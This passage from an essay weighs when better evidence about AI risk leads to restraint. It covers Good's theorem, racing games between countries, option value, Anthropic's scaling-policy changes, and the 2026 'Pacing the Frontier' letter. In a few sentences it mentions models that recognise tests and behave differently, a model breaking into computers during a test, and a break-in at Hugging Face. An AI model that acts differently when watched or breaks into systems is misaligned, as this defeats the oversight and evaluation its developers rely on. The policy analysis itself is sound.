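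Good also assumed that people have a definite probability for each possibility, which many people don't have for AI risk. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for people with imprecise beliefs under several plausible rules for making decisions. Suppose, for example, that the sceptic knows only that the tool's accuracy is between 20% and 80%, and judges each option by the worst estimate that fits the evidence. The estimated risk could then be anything from 1.3% to 9.6% after either a warning or a reassuring report, since the tool may be wrong more often than right. The sceptic therefore slows down whatever the tool reports, at a loss of 5, though going ahead without consulting it had an expected loss of only 3.45. A tool of unknown quality could thus add restraint without informing anyone, but a sceptic who foresaw this would decline to use it.

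### When the backer and the decision-maker disagree

Good's theorem applies to people who judge evidence by their own beliefs and then act on it themselves. Someone who funds a tool for a government to use is in a different position, because the government will interpret the results according to its own beliefs.

By the worried person's estimate, the sceptic's plan to go ahead has an expected loss of 24.1, and giving the sceptic the tool would reduce it to 8.3. This gain of about 16 is far more than the 1.19 that the sceptic expects. But if the cautious person is in charge, the worried person should expect the same tool to do harm. The cautious person already plans to slow down, with a loss of 5. The tool would raise the expected loss to 8.3, mostly because there is a 16% chance that the high-risk world is real and the tool gives a reassuring report anyway. The worried person should want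 the cautious person to have the tool only if it is right more than about 96% of the time.

So a person can rationally want to keep good evidence from someone who would rationally want to see it. This is awkward to defend, because it is reasonable only if the worried person's 0.8 is better founded than the cautious person's 0.3, and that is what they disagree about.

### Restraint only when the danger is real

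Supporters of epistemic tools can concede that accurate tools won't always support restraint and reply that they shouldn't. Everyone should want a tool that slows AI development when the risk is high and lets it continue when the risk is low.

This reply is convincing for anyone whose aim is good decisions. In the low-risk world, a slowdown causes a loss of 5 to prevent an expected loss of 0.5. An 80% tool will sometimes fail to warn in the high-risk world, but the cautious person should still accept that. Those failures add 1.5 to this person's expected loss, while the tool reduces it by 2.5 by preventing pointless slowdowns.

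The reply changes the aim, though, because anyone who relies on it has to count it as a success when the cautious person sees a reassuring report and goes ahead. A fair test is whether they would help pay for a tool that goes to a government already planning to slow down. Someone who would fund tools only for governments that are racing is still aiming at restraint.

If designers aim for both by making the tool err on the side of caution, it can lose all influence on the sceptics they most want to persuade. Suppose they adjust it to give a warning 95% of the time in the high-risk world and 60% of the time in the low-risk world. A sceptic who knows this will put the risk at only 4.9% after a warning, just below the threshold, and will go ahead whatever the tool reports. The adjustment could work on a sceptic who didn't know about it, but only by deceiving them.

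### Whether new evidence would mostly add restraint

Another reply is that AI companies are already moving about as fast as they can, so new evidence can do little except increase restraint. In the example, this would mean that every decision-maker is like the sceptic.

How far that is true depends on how much restraint there would be without the tool. If everyone whose decision the tool could change follows its report, the share of those decisions that end in restraint will, on average, equal the probability of a warning. The tool therefore adds restraint if that probability is higher than the share that would have ended in restraint without it. The worried person puts the probability of a warning at 0.68, and the sceptic puts it at 0.26. If none of these decision-makers were holding back now, both people should expect the tool to add restraint. If a third were already holding back, the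 worried person should still expect more restraint, but the sceptic should expect less.

Developers and governments have already adopted some restraints. Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its most capable models with stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons. Rules including laws in California and New York and a European code of practice have begun to require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). These rules are mild, but governments could still loosen them or decline to strengthen them. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were stricter, but the company lifted many of them within weeks.

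Restraints that people adopted because they were unsure are especially likely to give way to better evidence. Anthropic says that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests don't show that the risk is high either. It therefore applied safeguards as a precaution. A clear result in either direction would settle the matter, and a finding of low risk would remove the reason for the safeguards.

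A reassuring finding can also prevent restraints that have not yet been adopted. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Suppose that such a proposal has a 30% chance of success, which a warning would raise to 60% and a reassuring report would lower to 10%. On average, the worried person should expect the tool to raise the chance to 44%, while the sceptic should expect it to lower the chance to 23%, even though a reassuring report would change no current policy.

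The reply is therefore strongest for decisions companies are making now, under pressure to move fast, and weaker for laws and agreements still under discussion. It also weakens as campaigners for restraint succeed, because a low-risk finding could then undo more restraints.

### Why an accurate warning may slow nobody

In the example, one person decides how fast to go, and a slowdown removes the risk. Neither is true when countries compete. In Carlsmith's case of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country's best choice also depends on how much it values the different futures in which people survive.

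Suppose your country values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. The rival sees everything the same way, with the roles reversed. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The table compares this case with one where there is no danger and one where your country values a future its rival leads at 0 and a shared future at 0.5.

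| Your country's expected payoff | Only you rush | Neither rushes | Both rush | Only the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Carlsmith's risks | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Carlsmith's risks, with no value in a rival-led future | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |

An accurate warning can help most when a country wrongly believes there is no danger, because a country that believes this will rush regardless of what its rival does.

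With Carlsmith's risks, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each does better to wait if it expects the other to wait. An accurate warning that both believe therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't end a race by itself. Your country should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that expecting a rival to defect can be self-fulfilling, and an accurate forecast can be self-fulfilling in the same way. The AI forecasters Alexander consulted thought a treaty between the United States and China very unlikely. A government that took this as a guide to whether its rival would hold back would keep racing.

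Two countries that each see no value in a future led by the other are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither rushed. Better risk estimates can't help, because their estimates are already correct. They need an agreement that each can enforce, or some other change in what they gain by rushing.

With these figures, the prisoner's dilemma arises only if a country values a rival-led future at less than about a ninth of one that it leads itself. That is extreme, though perhaps not for governments that expect to lose their independence. If waiting lowered the risk only to 30%, the threshold would rise from a ninth to about 0.43, which reflects a much more ordinary degree of hostility. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses payoffs that make restraint even more fragile. A country gets 3 if neither races or if it races alone,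 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does, so any doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice.

Companies may also weigh the outcomes differently from the public. If a company would lose 15 instead of 5 by slowing down, because customers would move to competitors, the sceptic's estimate of 9.6% after a warning would be too low for it to slow down. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want the companies to stop training new models, and some fear that executives will put profits first. Anonymous employees may not be typical. The companies have also responded to some extent, as OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay releases and Anthropic delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. But the executives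 have access to much the same evidence as these employees, and they have not stopped training new models.

### What else a warning can reveal

Analysis that reveals a large risk may also reveal large benefits. If the report that raised the sceptic's estimate to 9.6% also convinced them that they would lose 12 by slowing down, they would still go ahead. A test that catches a model breaking into well-protected computers warns of a safety problem, but a spy agency could also read it as evidence that the model would be useful. Even accurate analysis could create a prisoner's dilemma between two countries that might otherwise both have waited, if it convinces them that whichever builds superintelligence first will permanently dominate the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind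 a rival seemed unacceptable.

The race to build the first atomic bomb was partly like this. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay while scientists did more calculations. The calculations made the danger look improbable, but Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the government's haste partly to its uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. Accurate information about Germany would have restrained him, at least, more than a better estimate of the physical danger.

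But information about rivals can also speed up a race. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, each of two countries chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety means slower progress, and the winner's level is its chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm both. If each knows how capable the other is, and even a tiny lead decides the race, the leader's best level of safety is its lead divided by the hostility between them, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90% chance. So it is dangerous for the countries to learn that the race is close, but learning that one is far ahead lets both take more care. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, openness is on balance safer than secrecy.

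Their historical examples also point both ways. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, Soviet boasts led American officials to think their country was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since many other things influenced both governments.

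Good's theorem doesn't rule any of this out, because it is about one person deciding alone. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that in nearly every game, some increase in information can leave a player worse off, unless one limits in advance how the game may change. Tests of AI models carry this risk because they measure abilities as well as dangers. According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a developer that sees a competitor's results could realise it is falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Publishing less detail would help, but would also make the findings harder for outsiders to check.

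### Anthropic's attempt to build agreement with evidence

Anthropic has tried something close to what supporters of these tools have in mind. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. It also hoped evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act.

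In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this hope had mostly failed. Its models approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, so it could make only a weak case to others. It supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Meanwhile, governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps some stricter commitments, but they apply only if the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

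This only partly tests the hope, because the evidence was unclear and a decisive warning might have persuaded more people. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer a looser policy, so its account of why it changed course deserves some caution. The original policy had some effect, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. But these were mostly promises to test models and protect them, which is much less demanding than stopping.

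A warning also has to convince more people as the number of developers grows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the spread of AI systems that can help with AI research would make a coordinated pause harder. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of acting on a warning, the chance that all of them act is 81% for two developers and 35% for ten.

### Backing tools, restraint or both

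People who want restraint can pay for better analysis, or they can work on restraint directly by campaigning for laws and developing ways to verify a pause. Carlsmith calls giving society the option to slow down "building the brakes". The table shows the expected cost in the one-person example, calculated from each person's own beliefs, if somebody also has to create the ability to slow down.

| Probability of the high-risk world | Neither | Tool only | Brakes only | Both |
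|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sceptic) | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| 0.3 (cautious person) | 9.35 | 9.35 | 5.00 | 3.98 |
| 0.8 (worried person) | 24.10 | 24.10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The tool doesn't help anyone who can't slow down. A sceptic without the tool would never use the brakes, so having them makes no difference. A cautious person gets most of the benefit from the brakes, and adding the tool prevents some unnecessary slowdowns.

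A worried person who wants a sceptical government to slow down could instead campaign for a law that forces a slowdown whatever the evidence. By the worried person's estimate, a successful campaign would save 19.1, while a tool that the sceptic trusted and could act on would save 15.8. If both cost the same, the tool is the better investment when its chance of success is more than about 1.2 times the campaign's. For an undecided person who gives the high-risk world a probability of 0.45, the savings are nearly equal, at 8.8 for the law and 8.5 for the tool. The sceptic would lose 1.55 from the law and gain 1.19 from the tool, so the tool should also meet less opposition.

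Institutions that could slow AI development would be difficult to build, especially internationally. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about national regulators, which could examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. An international body might need to see a country's most valuable methods to judge whether a new system was safe, and governments would expect its staff to leak them. The need for trustworthy analysis could therefore make an international agreement harder to reach. AI tools that check a safety claim without revealing how the system works would help with both the analysis and the agreement, so they are especially worth funding.

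A pause would also be hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half years. But progress would probably be slower during a pause, and Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining one for at least a few years.

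Restraint also has dangers. Carlsmith worries most about concentrating power in whoever enforces restraint, and about democracies losing their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith still supports serious work on restraint alongside technical safety work, and rejects the view that people concerned about AI should give up safety research to campaign for a ban.

For anyone unsure how high the risk is, the most sensible course is to back both better analysis and direct efforts to slow development. The balance should depend on what keeps the people in charge from slowing down. If they doubt the danger, better analysis may change their decision. If they accept it but don't trust their rivals to slow down too, money spent on verifying that rivals do so will probably help more than another estimate of the risk.

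## Whether to hold back while the analysis is under way

A serious study of AI risk may take a year, and by then developers may have released the system under study. Holding back until the results arrive can make sense even for someone who expects the risk to be low, as long as going ahead would be hard to undo and the results might change their mind.

### What a wait is worth to the sceptic

The sceptic in the earlier example, who gives the high-risk world a probability of only 0.1, expects to gain 1.19 from a tool that is right 80% of the time. Suppose the tool doesn't exist yet, and going ahead before it is ready would be irreversible. The sceptic should then wait for the tool if the loss from waiting is less than 1.19. For a tool that is always right, the limit is 2.5.

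A full slowdown costs 5 in this example. If that represents five years of slower progress, the sceptic should accept a wait of up to 14 months for the imperfect tool and up to two and a half years for the perfect one, while thinking it 90% likely that the risk will turn out to be low. The limits are lower if the sceptic might be able to reverse course after a warning:

| How often the tool is right | Longest wait if going ahead can't be undone | Longest wait if there is a 50% chance of undoing it |
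|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 80% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 22 months | 11 months |
| 100% | 30 months | 15 months |

The last column assumes that nothing goes wrong before the warning comes. If the sceptic could always reverse course in time, waiting would never be worthwhile, because they could go ahead now and stop later if necessary.

A person who puts the probability of the high-risk world below about 0.04 shouldn't wait for the 80% tool at all, since neither of its possible results would change their decision. They should still wait a while for certainty, up to six months if their probability is 0.02.

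In this calculation, waiting does not make AI safer. In the earlier formula for the threshold, waiting was worthwhile only because safety work lowered the risk. A real delay could bring both safety work and information, so a person whose estimate is somewhat below that threshold may still have good reason to wait.

### Option value, and when it fails

Economists first worked out this argument for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the alternative is irreversible and more information is coming. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods, in which a government can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again once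 it knows more.

Suppose that developed land will be worth 20 in the second period, while wild land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances. A government that goes by averages will develop, because 20 is more than 15. A government that waits can develop if the wild land proves worthless and preserve it otherwise, which gives 20 half the time and 30 the other half, or 25 on average. The difference of 5 is the option value:

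option value = E[max(developed, wild)] − max(E[developed], E[wild])

The government should wait unless developing now would bring more than 5 in the first period. The same inequality is behind Good's theorem, so the option value can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But Fisher points out that postponing the decision has value only because the government learns something by waiting. A pause in AI development would have no option value if nobody studied the danger during it.

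Irreversibility can also be a reason to go ahead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. If a government pauses AI and a hostile rival takes the lead, ending the pause may not win the lead back. Any deaths during the pause that better medicine would have prevented are also permanent. So a decision-maker has to compare what each choice would rule out, not just show that releasing a dangerous system would be irreversible.

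Harm that builds up gradually complicates the question further. Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980, which is that better information should reduce what society does today if and only if the future value of doing slightly more today is a concave function of society's beliefs. This means that the value is lower on average when the evidence will push beliefs to extremes than when it will leave them in the middle. It is often hard to tell whether a given problem meets this condition.

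Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what it requires for a product that may prove toxic, where the harm depends on the total amount that people use over two periods. Scientists report on the toxicity between the periods. Better research has two opposite effects on how much people should use at first:

- People will respond more efficiently to the danger later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now.
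- Their later use will depend more on what the scientists report, which makes the future less certain. This gives people who are prudent, in the sense that they save more when the future is riskier, a reason to hold back now.

For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of harm, the second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the two effects cancel out. If well-being levels off faster than that, better research is a reason to use more of the product now. Jones's planner stopped using AI much earlier under this last assumption, so an assumption that favours stopping AI early can also weaken the case for caution while research continues.

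Irreversibility still favours restraint in this model. In one numerical example where prudence is high enough, going from no information to the best available cuts first-period use from 10 to 4 if people can reverse the accumulation, and to less than 2 if they can't. When prudence is too low, better information and irreversibility have opposing effects, so first-period use can rise or fall.

Gollier and colleagues' condition matters most for harms such as misinformation, which grow with use and which people can reduce by cutting back. Human extinction is more like building on the only piece of wild land, so the simpler argument fits it better. But unsettled science and the prospect of more research are not enough on their own to justify every restriction on AI.

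### Learning by waiting or learning by using

Two models apply these ideas to AI and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a technology that any part of the economy can adopt. It makes output grow faster, but it may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. An industry should adopt it once the extra output this year is greater than

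P(a disaster is coming) × yearly rate of arrival if so × P(stuck) × loss if stuck

In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology are then stuck with it. The first three terms therefore multiply to 0.5% a year. People become more confident that no disaster is coming as time passes without one, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

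The best rate of adoption is very slow. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the formula implies that the least dangerous industries should start using it after about 18 years, and the most dangerous after about 40. If it raises growth to 3.8%, the least dangerous should start after about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60, because faster progress also increases the damage they could do. Private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely.

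*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, about how people learn of the danger. In their model, people learn as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his model, people learn by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to discover any harm.

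Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. If society couldn't learn whether AI was harmful, it shouldn't use it, because the expected damage of 1.2 per period is greater than the benefit. But suppose using AI everywhere in the first period would show for certain whether it was harmful, and society could then stop. The first period has an expected loss of 0.2. The second has an expected gain of 0.7, because there is a 70% chance that AI proves harmless and society keeps using it. The expected gain over both periods is 0.5, so society should use AI everywhere in the first period to learn whether it is harmful.

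If society can't stop afterwards, the best choice depends more on its starting beliefs. With a 20% chance of harm, it should adopt AI in about two-thirds of the economy at first, though without the chance to learn it would have adopted AI everywhere. With a 27% chance, it should try AI in about 45% of the economy, though otherwise it wouldn't have used it at all. With a 30% chance, it should stay out. This table summarises how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption in Gans's model:

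| How society learns | If it can undo adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for moderate pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman partly accept the point. They write that early adoption may help people learn about misuse, which could justify trying the technology in a few industries first. Neither model includes rival countries, and Gans is mainly concerned with ordinary harms rather than extinction.

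Gans's assumption is often the better one for those ordinary harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Laboratory tests can't show, for instance, how schools will change once every pupil has a chatbot.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, are harder to classify. Developers can learn much about dangerous abilities without releasing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Astra. Laboratory tests are much less informative about whether a model will behave well in use, because many models identify the situation as a possible test. That may be a reason to learn from wide use, as society does in Gans's model, where it suffers the harm once, understands it and stops. But nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that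 killed everyone, so people can learn about such a danger from wide use only through lesser accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face was a lesser accident, and it happened during a test rather than after a release.

The best time to hold back therefore depends on where the danger and the information come from. A company that stops before training a model can't study it, whereas one that trains the model and delays its release can run tests, improve safeguards and still decide not to release it. Delaying release resembles Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and then pause. It fails if the main danger comes from using the model inside the company to build its successor, since that could begin long before any release. The longest wait should come before publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take them back.

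### Whether rules should wait for evidence

A similar dispute concerns what evidence governments should require before they regulate AI. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help produce it. They want governments to encourage developers to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. They also want governments to monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

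Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can become a reason to do nothing. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. Evidence about AI is also biased towards harms that have happened before and are easy to measure, and companies choose much of what the public sees. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and study risks.

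The two proposals overlap heavily because both include rules that produce evidence. Such rules restrict developers very little and are useful whether the risk turns out to be high or low. They also make a temporary pause more worthwhile. In the example, rules that raised a tool's accuracy from 65% to 80% would increase the wait the sceptic should accept from two months to 14.

People still disagree about what should happen before the evidence arrives. NTIA's report on open-weight models recommended leaving them unrestricted in the meantime, which amounts to going ahead. The sceptic would choose that too if waiting meant giving up a lot or going ahead were easy to undo, but not if a short wait would provide the evidence to settle an irreversible decision. Casper and colleagues' warning is strongest when the companies that want to go ahead also control the evidence, because a developer gains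 by not looking for a danger if the government won't act until somebody proves there is one.

The opposite rule, which restricts AI until somebody proves that it is safe, has a similar weakness, because people who want a permanent ban gain by rejecting every study. A time limit on the wait would help with both problems. For example, a government could hold back one kind of release for a year, pay for specified tests in that time, and say beforehand which results would end or extend the restriction. If the year ended without useful results, the government would need another reason to continue.

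### Building the means to slow down

Another approach is to keep developing AI for now while building the brakes that Carlsmith recommends. These may be feasible partly because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could use to limit development. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable for a national law to forbid companies to go further until a neutral third party has certified that they meet clear safety standards. Political support for such measures is limited now but could grow quickly as AI starts to transform the world, and the measures will be more useful if somebody has already designed them.

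In the sceptic's calculation, brakes reduce the need to hold back. Without them, going ahead is irreversible, and the sceptic should accept a loss of up to 1.19 from waiting. If good brakes left only a 20% chance that the warning would come too late to stop, the sceptic should accept a loss of no more than 0.24, or about three months of slower progress. People who dislike pauses therefore have a reason to want brakes too.

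Mechanisms for slowing or stopping AI development are less useful if progress could speed up suddenly, since the warning might come too late. They also have to exist before anyone needs them, so a promise to negotiate a treaty after the first alarming test result would barely address the sceptic's concern.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. It also says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories argue that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country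 from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it gives no estimate of the risk. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they don't want a pause but want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

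People with very different views of the danger could therefore sign it, including two whom thezvi quotes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence, and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace that would still be faster than today's. They would probably disagree about what to do if they had to choose now, but both want to have the choice.

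The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Dawn Song, who wrote the paper on evidence-based policy with Bommasani, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

An early count by Andrew Trask, included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The letter therefore can't be taken to represent the views of AI workers in general. But the low percentages don't show that most employees disagree with it, since many of those who didn't sign may never have considered it.

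The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports an objection from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, but a weaker one to the insiders' letter, which asks for tools that could reveal whether China had slowed down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable.

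Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories "could just stop". That is a fair complaint about executives who set their own company's pace, though a company that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to continue. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks the danger is now high enough that stopping alone is rational, partly because doing so would make it easier for others to follow. If Irving is right, asking for an option to slow down later isn't enough.

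Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web calls this a charge, not a proven motive. The design of the tools matters more than the signatories' motives. A system that checked only the largest training runs would cost a small company little, while a licence for every model could protect the companies that already lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects to tight control itself. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports his view that giving everyone access to powerful AI guards against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Carlsmith has a similar worry about whoever enforces restraint.

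Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complains that the letter is too mild. He compares the situation to engineers promoting a bridge while experts disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is small or very large. Stronger wording would have been more candid about the danger, but it would probably have lost signatories like Ball. His support shows that people can want the option of slowing down without expecting a catastrophe.

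By September, Amodei wanted more than the option to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Someone who feared that the letter was a first step towards a slowdown could cite this as confirmation. But a person who keeps an option open should be willing to use it when the evidence changes, and Amodei says it had.

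In a second essay at the end of November, Dario Amodei still rejected a complete stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and that governments should try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China would allow.

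Such an agreement would depend on the tools the letter requested. Nearly four months after the letter appeared, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought nobody knew what pacing AI would mean in practice. He expected governments to attempt it soon anyway, and warned that they would try a flawed version if nobody had worked out a better one.
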